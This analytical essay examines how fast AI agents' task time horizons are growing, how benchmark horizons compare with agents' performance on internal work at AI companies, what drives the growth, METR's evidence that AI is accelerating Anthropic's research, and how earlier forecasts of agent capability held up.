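In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) was sceptical that AI would soon improve itself at runaway speed. A newer essay by Naam tries to measure the whole gap between test results and real work, and argues that time horizons from tests greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work.

Naam uses a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate its 80% horizon on METR's tasks, which is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The essay then compares this estimate with the 80% horizon of agents inside the company that made the model. The ratios are 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

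Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. That is 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the horizon for Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's published success rates give a similar result, shown in the table. It comes from fitting METR's curve to the rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks, using each range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

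| Horizon without human help | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |

These estimates are rough because there are only two data points per month. The 80% horizons are especially rough because they are far below the lengths of the tasks measured. But the estimates suggest that Naam's low figure for OpenAI is plausible.

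They also help explain why Naam finds a widening gap. The 80% horizon hardly grew, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's newest tests. So Naam's argument that real-world progress is much slower than progress on tests depends heavily on using the 80% horizon.

#### Is Anthropic ahead?

Naam relies on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures. One objection is that Anthropic's agents may be much better. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. Anthropic then caught up with OpenAI and took the lead.

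In its assessment of Anthropic, METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But most of the evidence is redacted, so outsiders can't examine it. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

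If Anthropic's models are ahead of OpenAI's, that could explain part of the 133-fold ratio, which compares OpenAI's internal work with the best models from any company. It wouldn't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare each company's internal results with test estimates for its own models.

#### Is the ECI a good bridge?

Naam has to convert ECI scores into horizons on METR's tasks, and for the newest models this conversion extends beyond the range METR can measure reliably. The original horizons are uncertain too, but even if they were too long by a factor of 2.3, a possibility ErnestScribbler considered, the ratio for OpenAI would still be about 14.

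The short internal horizons are also a problem because they fall in the range where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems. If the same is true of OpenAI's work, an agent with a 12-minute horizon may be only slightly weaker than one with a 30-minute horizon. Using 30 minutes instead of 12 would reduce the ratio from 133 to 53.

#### Impossible and unrepresentative tasks

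Some of the jobs researchers give agents may be impossible, for instance because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. Such jobs greatly affect an 80% horizon. If 20% of jobs were impossible, even a perfect agent could only just reach 80%. If 15% were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest.

Given the slope of METR's curve for Opus 4.6, that second case would make the 80% horizon about ten times shorter but reduce the 50% horizon by only about 45%. Impossible jobs would also slow the growth of the 80% horizon as agents improved, which is the same pattern as in OpenAI's figures. Nobody has published the share of jobs that are impossible, so this explanation is still a guess.

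The jobs aren't a random sample of research work either. Researchers may keep the hardest jobs for themselves, which would make agents look better than they are. They may also keep quick, easy jobs because explaining them to an agent takes too long, which would have the opposite effect.

#### What remains of the argument

Missing context could account for much of the 33-fold ratio. If OpenAI's time estimates are for a researcher who knows the project, they would be lower than METR's, which are for newcomers, on the same task. METR found that newcomers to its own software took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew it. Dividing 33 by that difference leaves a ratio of about two to seven, and even a modest share of impossible jobs could account for the rest. The 33-fold ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much tests exaggerate agents' underlying ability.

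Failures caused by missing information or a badly described job still matter to someone deciding what to delegate. OpenAI's researchers can apparently rely on an agent only for jobs of roughly 10 to 20 minutes if they need it to succeed four times out of five without help. They can delegate much longer jobs if they can check the result quickly and accept half the attempts failing.

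## What makes task length grow

Agents can do longer tasks mainly because they make fewer mistakes at each step and correct more of the ones they do make. Larger models, reinforcement learning, bigger token budgets, better scaffolds and teams of agents all help. Since late 2025, AI systems have probably also sped up the research behind these improvements, but Anthropic has redacted most of the best evidence for that.

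### Why small improvements matter so much

Suppose one uncorrected mistake at any step of a job ruins it. If the agent has a probability *e* of making such a mistake at each step, its chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − e)^n. That chance falls to a half at about 0.69/*e* steps.

| Steps with an uncorrected mistake | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 2% | 34 steps |
| 1% | 69 steps |
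| 0.5% | 138 steps |
| 0.1% | 693 steps |

Raising an agent's accuracy from 99% to 99.5% per step would barely show up in a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of job the agent can complete. Fixing mistakes also lets an agent complete longer jobs. An agent that goes wrong at 2% of steps but fixes 95% of its mistakes leaves errors at only 0.1% of steps, so it can complete jobs about 20 times as long as an agent with the same error rate that fixes none.

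This is the constant-failure-rate model with task length measured in steps. It fits METR's data imperfectly, but it shows how steady, modest gains in accuracy can produce exponential growth in task length.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

A larger model with more pretraining generally predicts text better, so it makes fewer mistakes when it writes code or interprets an error message.

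Claude Mythos Preview may have improved quickly because its training run was unusually big. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote in spring 2026 that Anthropic's own benchmark index showed about six months of progress in two months. The model also cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times larger. An unusually big training run would bring forward gains that were coming anyway, and Anthropic could not keep increasing its computing at that rate. Todd thought the most likely explanations were the bigger training run and chance (including Anthropic catching up after a slow period), but couldn't rule out that the model had learned more general skills or that AI had sped up the research.

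Reinforcement learning trains a model on whole jobs and scores only the result. An attempt that recovers from a mistake gets the same score as one with no mistakes, so the model learns to check its work and try another approach. If all of a model's attempts at a task fail, or all succeed, the scores don't show which behaviour was better. Developers therefore need harder tasks as models improve.

Newsroom America reports that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. This fits the earlier sections, where agents improved fastest on work a computer can check.

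### Why reinforcement learning gains may slow

Some commentators argued in early 2026 that the faster growth since 2024 would be temporary. Companies had been using only a small part of their training compute (the computation used to train a model) for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that part very quickly at little extra cost. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, the compute used for it can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

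An example shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose pretraining uses 99 units of computation and reinforcement learning uses one.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 100 units | |
| 10 units | 109 units | 9% |
| 100 units | 199 units | 83% |
| 1,000 units | 1,099 units | 5.5-fold |

The first tenfold increase needs almost no extra training compute, but the third needs total training compute to grow 5.5-fold, which would take 15 to 19 months if it grew three- or fourfold a year.

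The argument depends on companies finding no way to get the same gains with less computation, such as better training methods or tasks. Companies also don't publish the share of their computation they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how close the limit is. The figures reported from METR's November update show no slowdown yet, with task length doubling about every 3.6 months.

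### More computation during the job

Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it process more tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran agents with small and very large token limits. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens improved results on software tests by about 25%. On AISI's own hacking exercises, about 8% of the tasks took at least ten million tokens for any agent to solve.

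Budgets had a large effect on the 80% time horizon for these exercises.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Best models at the time | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

A token budget 20 times as large made the horizon six or seven times as long. It also made the trend for models released over the previous year about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Part of the growth in measured task length can therefore come from evaluators allowing agents to use more tokens.

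Longer tasks need more computation even when an agent works efficiently. For each of 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI took the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens. The tokens required rose roughly in proportion to the time a human needs, or somewhat more slowly, with a fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so a 40-hour task would need between 13 and 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. AISI also gives round figures of millions of tokens for an hour's work and billions for a week's, but these imply a much steeper rise and give only a loose idea of the scale.

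Agents do somewhat worse on METR's costlier tasks, as expected given that those tasks are also longer. This doesn't mean that extra spending makes an agent worse. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* describes two reasons a longer task can cost more. If a one-hour task costs $3 in tokens and a ten-hour task costs $30, the agent is doing more work, and it still costs the same fraction of what a person would be paid for the task. If the ten-hour task costs $3,000, the agent has reached the point where it needs huge amounts of extra computation for small gains. According to the post, better models should reach that point later, which would let them do longer tasks at a reasonable price.

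An agent's success also depends on how its token budget is divided among attempts. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the amount of computation an agent needs for a given task varies within a fairly narrow range. If a task needs about 20 million tokens, one attempt of 50 million will probably succeed, while ten attempts of five million each will probably all stop too early. Across many tasks with different requirements, the success rate rises by about the same amount each time the budget doubles.

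More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model AISI tried stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where agents can check their own work, for instance by running a program.

### Scaffolds, memory and teams

A scaffold lets an agent check its work. If the agent can run a program and detect that it failed, it can fix a mistake that would otherwise have ended the task. Anthropic dates the first rise in its engineers' code output to 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it for people to copy and paste.

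Memory also becomes more important as jobs get longer, since the scaffold resends the history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a job of 100 steps processes about five million tokens of input. A job of 1,000 steps processes about 500 million, or 100 times as much for ten times as many steps. Compaction limits this growth. If it keeps the history to 100,000 tokens or fewer, the longer job processes at most 100 million. But if compaction drops an important detail, the agent may repeat an earlier mistake. Caching further reduces computation by reusing work on text the system has already processed.

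Teams of agents can get around some of these limits because each agent has its own context window. One agent can work on a single part of the job without keeping the history of the rest in its context, and another can look for errors, as in the worker-critic loop used for freelance projects. In OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, nearly 100 agents proved an easier result that a much larger group then built on. Teams help less when each step depends on the one before.

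### The supply of computation

Companies need chips to train agents and to run them. Josh You estimates for Epoch AI that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023 (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Emberson reports that the total computing power of all available AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*).

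Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, largely because of newer chips.

Even a 4.6-fold increase in capacity may not keep up with longer tasks. At a doubling every 3.6 months, task length grows tenfold in a year. If the tokens required grow in proportion, the added capacity would still leave room for less than half as many of the longest tasks agents can do. Models that need fewer tokens per task would ease the shortage. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Todd reported in spring that the price of computing had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% annually.

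Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Both companies' spending is growing faster than the computing power of new chips, so they are probably taking a rising share of the supply. Their share can't rise indefinitely, and when it stops rising, their computing power will grow more slowly unless chip production speeds up.

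### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If agents do part of the research on new models, better agents can speed up progress. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR examined whether this had begun. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. They held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, hiring and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models.

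METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
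| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The overall judgement also draws on redacted evidence. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

Unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos, with no other change of pace. The unreleased models fit that explanation less well, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

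*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. This counts against Todd's suggestion of an unusually large training run, at least as an explanation of the whole year. METR thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but that by October AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress was twice as fast as before and AI contributed 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would have made research about 1.7 times as fast.

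That last step is much less certain than the rise in test scores. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. In informal polls, staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since someone can prepare experiments much faster and still have to wait for the results.

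Outsiders can't check most of the case because of the redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In its public August report, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two. The private version's central estimate was just under two, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

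A small experiment gives more direct evidence that newer agents speed up research work. METR randomly assigned people to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a model-training script run faster. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what the other group achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one well-defined task, so the figure may not apply to research in general, but it doesn't depend on people's impressions of their own productivity.

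### From eight times the code to faster research

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company itself called this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a note by METR's Thomas Kwa with which some colleagues disagree, estimates what it means for research. The simplest version uses a standard economic model:

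U = M^β

- **U** is how many times more research a person gets done.
- **M** is how many times more code they produce.
- **β** is the share of their time that coding took before AI.

If coding took up half of research time, eight times as much code would yield 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because, in the model, AI speeds up only coding.

If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, as Amdahl's law assumes, researchers can at most double their output, including code. But the amount of code rose eightfold, so either researchers can substitute code for some of their other work, for example by running more experiments instead of thinking longer about which to run, or much of the extra code is worth little.

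Kwa considers at length the second possibility, that AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first developer trial, people wrote very roughly 1.8 times as much code per job when they could use AI. People also create things they would never have bothered to make by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and they may write more code just because it has become fun. Kwa still thinks coding agents have probably more than doubled researchers' output, with 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate.

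Research also needs chips, so a further step turns researchers' output into the speed of AI progress. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

Speed of progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here *L* is the increase in research labour and *C* the increase in computing. With *C* held at 1, the estimates are as follows.

| | Research labour | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, eight times the code | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
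| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Allowing for wordier code | 1.8 to 2.1 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |

An eightfold increase in code therefore amounts to a speed-up of less than two times. These figures, from July, are close to the 1.7 implied by METR's October judgement, but both depend on rough assumptions. Greenblatt's own estimate in spring was lower. He thought AI had multiplied labour productivity by about 1.6. Todd calculated that this would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast.

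### The feedback loop and the compute bottleneck

A one-time speed-up is different from progress that keeps accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback loop into three stages and asks how METR's findings apply to each.

1. **Better models provide more research labour.** Davidson finds this effect much stronger than expected, because a moderate rise in the capabilities index brought a large increase in labour.
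2. **More labour increases the total research effort.** This depends on whether researchers can make progress without a matching increase in chips. Davidson now thinks the effect is stronger, but that a shortage of computing could still limit it.
3. **More research effort produces better models.** Davidson raises this estimate only slightly. Some recent progress came from reinforcement learning making improvements easier to find, rather than from more effort.

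The loop speeds up only if its three stages together are strong enough. If a 10% improvement in models leads to a further improvement of more than 10% in the same amount of time, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips. If the further improvement is only 5%, each round adds less than the last, and continued growth depends on more computing power or other inputs. Davidson argues that even someone who doubts that AI caused the recent acceleration can't dismiss the loop entirely, because faster progress without much more labour would mean that the third stage is stronger than expected.

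The dispute over computing is mainly about the second stage. Some economists expect extra labour to do little to speed up research unless the supply of chips also grows faster. Davidson thinks the roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest form of this view, because growth in computing had not accelerated. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

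Today's speed-up isn't enough to predict what would happen with far more AI labour. The table compares Greenblatt's formula with 1/(0.55/L + 0.45), in which labour and chips are much harder to substitute for each other. Both formulas use the same pair of initial weights for these inputs and hold computing fixed.

| Research labour | Greenblatt's formula | Harder to substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.8 times faster | 1.6 times faster |
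| 10 times | 3.5 times faster | 2.0 times faster |
| 100 times | 12.6 times faster | 2.2 times faster |

The two formulas give results too close to distinguish using METR's data when labour triples. With 100 times the labour, one gives an enormous acceleration, while the other has almost reached its maximum.

Some improvements may also work only in very large models, so researchers could not find or use them without bigger training runs, however many agents they had. Davidson considers continued acceleration possible but far from inevitable, and expects AI progress to become two to three times faster if AI takes over all the research, even if progress then stops accelerating.

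## Extrapolating the trend, and how earlier forecasts fared

If the best agents' 50% time horizon was about 40 hours in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a work month in mid-2027 and a work year in mid-2028. If growth falls back to one doubling every seven months, the horizon will reach a work year in early 2030. Earlier forecasts of very fast growth in 2025 were premature, while those that extended the long-run trend into 2026 underestimated growth.

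### The calculation

The time until the horizon reaches a given length is:

Time needed = d × log₂(target / start)

- **d** is the doubling time.
- **start** is the current horizon.
- **target** is the length of interest, here a work month (167 hours) or a work year (2,000 hours).

Starting from 40 hours, the horizon would have to double 2.06 times to reach a work month and 5.64 times to reach a work year. The 40 hours is the "work week" that Faisal reports, which is treated here as a 50% horizon, although Faisal gives no success rate. The 80% row starts from METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 and uses the same two doubling times, because METR found very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons.

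| Horizon | Doubling time | Work month | Work year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, from 40 h in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 7 months (mid-2027) | 20 months (mid-2028) |
| | 7 months | 14 months (early 2028) | 40 months (early 2030) |
| 80%, from 1 h 10 min in February 2026 | 3.6 months | 26 months (spring 2028) | 39 months (spring 2029) |
| | 7 months | 50 months (spring 2030) | 75 months (spring 2032) |

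Going from an agent that can do a job 50% of the time to one that can do it 80% of the time takes about nine months at the faster rate and more than two years at the slower rate.

A wrong starting value shifts every date by the same amount. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models behind the work-week figure, was already in use in early September, and dating the starting value from then would also make the 50% dates two or three months earlier.

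An error in the doubling time shifts later forecast dates more than earlier ones. Changing the doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months delays the predicted date when agents can do tasks that take a person a month of work by 7 months, and the date for tasks that take a year of work by 19 months.

The 80% dates are less certain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article on Claude Mythos Preview from spring 2026, estimates that the 80% horizon has doubled every three to four months since 2024, but notes that growth may have slowed for the latest models. If the published 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of ten, as Moss argues, every date in the 80% rows moves by a year at the faster rate.

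All these dates are for test tasks. For real work, the horizon estimated earlier from OpenAI's internal records was 2 hours 13 minutes in October, with a doubling time of about five months. If that trend continues, the horizon will reach a work month in spring 2029 and a work year in late 2030. This projection rests on only two rough estimates, but using real work instead of test tasks changes the dates about as much as using a slow doubling time instead of a fast one.

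### Exponential or S-shaped?

The table assumes exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line, in which the horizon gains the same number of minutes each year, or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a particular date. That comparison ended before most of the faster growth of 2025 and 2026, and a single exponential no longer fits the whole series well. Two exponentials, with a break somewhere in 2024 or early 2025, fit better.

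An S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, then bends at a turning point and levels off. Ge and colleagues fitted one to METR's data in February 2026 and put the turning point in June 2025. A standard S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at the turning point. The best public model in June 2025, o3, had a horizon of about two hours, so a standard S-curve for the horizon with its turning point then would level off at about four hours. Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had a horizon of 12 hours.

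An S-curve fitted to the logarithm of the horizon would allow much more growth beyond the June 2025 level, but each doubling should then have started to take longer. Doublings took about 3.7 months each from o3 to Opus 4.6, and the figure reported in November is 3.6 months.

METR rejects S-curves for the time being because it has seen no sign of growth slowing down. Until growth slows, an S-curve can be fitted only to the left half of the S, and small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. *AGI Progress Journal* (2026), a personal blog, gives an S-curve from February 2026 with a ceiling of about 17 days, or 408 hours, roughly 100 times the ceiling implied by a turning point in June 2025. Growth may well level off eventually, but the horizon data can't yet show when.

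### Does each doubling get easier?

Some forecasters expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially. One argument is that going from one week to two may require less new ability than going from one hour to two, because long jobs are easier to split up.

In Cotra's examples, several people can hardly share the work of debugging one failing test, since each step depends on the exact state of the code. The parts of a simple browser game that takes a day to build constantly affect each other, so one person working alone would probably finish soonest. But for a month-long project, a team can write a design document, divide up the work and build the parts side by side. Hardly any year-long job is as difficult to divide as an hour-long bug fix, though a mathematician's year of struggling with one conjecture might be.

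If this is right, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size. Some agents would manage the project and assign pieces of the work to others, and all of them would keep detailed records. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on large projects benefit from an understanding of the whole that is never recorded. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers could do without that understanding might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and can do far more record-keeping than people would tolerate, so the approach could succeed on a surprisingly large class of software projects.

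The argument also raises a problem of definition, because METR wants the horizon to measure work that must be done in sequence, and by that standard many month-long projects are collections of shorter tasks. A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed using the calendar time a large team of people would need, which may be a better measure of how hard a long project is.

Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting with 3.6 months.

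| From 40 hours to | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| Work month | 7.4 months | 7.0 months |
| Work year | 20 months | 16 months |
| Any length at all | never | 36 months |

The last row is possible because the doubling times (3.6 months, then 3.24, then 2.92 and so on) add up to a finite total of 36 months. After that, the agent would succeed half the time on tasks of any length. Yet the two curves reach the work-month mark less than two weeks apart. It would take several more doublings, measured more precisely than METR can manage at present, to tell which curve agents were on.

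Stronger acceleration would show up sooner, but it hasn't so far. *AGI Progress Journal* published two projections in February 2026. In one, the horizon doubles about every four months on average, reaching 26 hours in August and 53 in December. In the other, the doubling time shrinks from about three months to two, and the horizon reaches 77 hours in August and 283 in December. For early September, the projections imply horizons of about 31 and 107 hours. The reported horizon of a work week is much closer to the first projection.

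### How earlier forecasts did

*Language models are doubling in power every 7 months* summarises an extrapolation from METR's March 2025 study, in which the best models would complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate by 2030. Shortly after the study, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Commenters in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, checked two of the scenario's milestones in summer 2025. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt looked back on arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. Cotra published a forecast for 2026 in January and revised it in March. A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted the 80% horizon at the end of 2026.

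| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month trend | 8 h at 50% in November 2026 | about 40 h |
| Very fast progress in 2025 | 8 h at 50% by August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| *AI 2027*, task length | 4 h at 80% by the end of 2025 | 1 h 10 min in February 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified | 85% by the end of August 2025 | about 75% |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 h at 50% by the end of 2026 | about 40 h by autumn |
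| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 3 to 4 h at 80% by the end of 2026 | reached in May 2026 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | over 100 h at 50% by the end of 2026 | about 40 h by autumn |

The eight-hour figure in the first row is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025, doubled three times over 21 months. METR's trend put the horizon too low by a factor of five, which is only about eight months of growth at the recent rate. Its forecast for 2030 looks likely to hold, and on the faster trend agents would reach the forecast level in mid-2027.

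Forecasts of fast progress in 2025 were wrong by similar factors in the other direction. The eight-hour horizon arrived with Opus 4.6, about six months later than ryan_greenblatt had thought possible.

#### AI 2027

*AI 2027* predicted that the 80% horizon would grow faster than exponentially. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. One commenter on tdo's thread called this strong evidence against the scenario's curve, because matching the curve would have required another model with a horizon almost ten times as long by the end of the year. No model came close by then. If the Forecasting Research Institute's range of three to four hours was reached in May 2026, the four-hour milestone came at least four months late.

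It is hard to say whether agents have caught up with the curve since then. Naam calculates that the horizons in *AI 2027* are 111 times those in OpenAI's internal records and 114 times those in Google's. Multiplying the internal horizons given earlier, about 12 and nine minutes, by these ratios puts the scenario at roughly 17 to 22 hours in autumn 2026. A horizon of three to four hours in April, doubling every 3.6 months, would have reached only eight to ten hours by September, short of the scenario. But Naam estimates from other benchmarks that the best models' horizon on September 1 is 26.7 hours, which would put them ahead of it.

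The missed SWE-bench milestone is weaker evidence about coding ability than it seems. The best score rose from about 64% when *AI 2027* appeared to 75%, around half the predicted increase. But because some of the benchmark's problems are flawed, a model without access to the answers might not have been able to score above about 84%.

The scenario did better on AI's effect on research, which its plot depends on. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), some of whom wrote *AI 2027*, compare the scenario with METR's assessment of Anthropic in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. If METR is right that AI now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. METR's estimate is much less certain than a benchmark score, but together these results suggest that *AI 2027* was too optimistic about how soon agents would do long tasks reliably, and perhaps too cautious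 about how useful they would be before that.

#### Cotra's two forecasts

Cotra's January forecast started from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a range from 15 hours (20th percentile) to 40 hours (80th percentile).

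Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a few weeks later. In March, Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt "much too conservative" and that agents would no longer struggle with 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours on the kind of software task METR uses, excluding jobs with an extremely precise specification, such as writing a C compiler, where agents already seemed to have passed 100 hours.

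The reported 40 hours equals the top of Cotra's January range, and on a logarithmic scale it is closer to 24 than to 100. But if 40 hours was the best horizon in early September and growth continued at one doubling every 3.6 months, the best horizon would be a little over 80 hours at the end of December, and the March forecast would be the more accurate one. METR may not be able to settle which forecast was better, because most of the human times in its new suite are estimates and the suite includes more open-ended work than Cotra had in mind.

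Much of the March revision came from a single result with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was slower to conclude that the pace had changed. In January 2026 it still described growth over 2025 as consistent with the historical trend, even though its new figures showed faster growth since 2024. Only a few leading models come out each year, so a forecaster has to choose between reacting to noise and noticing a real change late.

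### Estimating a horizon from other benchmarks

When METR hasn't published a horizon for a model, forecasters can estimate it from other tests.

1. They combine a model's benchmark scores into one ability score, usually with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or a variant of it.
2. They take the models that METR has measured and fit a straight line relating ability scores to the logarithm of the horizon.
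3. They find the new model's score on the line and read off its horizon.

The line predicts the logarithm of task length, so a small error in the ECI score becomes a large error in hours. If four points of ECI correspond to one doubling, a score that is four points too high doubles the estimate.

One forecaster tried the method in February 2026, before METR had tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecaster fitted a line to eight models released from o3 onwards, using ability scores based on ten benchmarks. The line matched GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 very well. For Opus 4.6, it predicted a far longer horizon than followers on social media expected, mostly because of one very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic had published the model's most flattering results and settled on a lower guess.

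| | Followers' average guess | Forecaster's guess | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 h | 8.7 h | 12 h |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.7 h | 8.25 h | 5.8 h |

Both guesses were the right order of magnitude, but they missed that Opus 4.6's horizon was twice as long as GPT-5.3-Codex's. When Google published scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro a few days later, the forecaster added them, and the method then put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. The order changed because the new scores altered the method's estimates of how difficult the tests were.

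*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* applied the same idea to Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's version of the index, progress after Opus 4.6 was 4.28 times as fast as before, so two months brought about as much progress as 8.6 months at the earlier pace. With one doubling every three months, that is 2.86 doublings, which would raise Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87 hours.

METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of the model, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, so 87 hours was probably too high. The article also gives scores read directly off Anthropic's chart, about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. A gain of eight points had previously taken about six months, or two doublings of the horizon, which would put Mythos Preview at roughly 49 hours. That is inside METR's interval and a little over half the 87 hours from the other reading of the same chart.

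The article also calculated that if the horizon doubled every month from then on, it would pass 11,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. It described this as unlikely and Mythos Preview as probably an outlier. By autumn the reported horizon was about 40 hours, nearly 300 times shorter than that projection, so the caution was justified.

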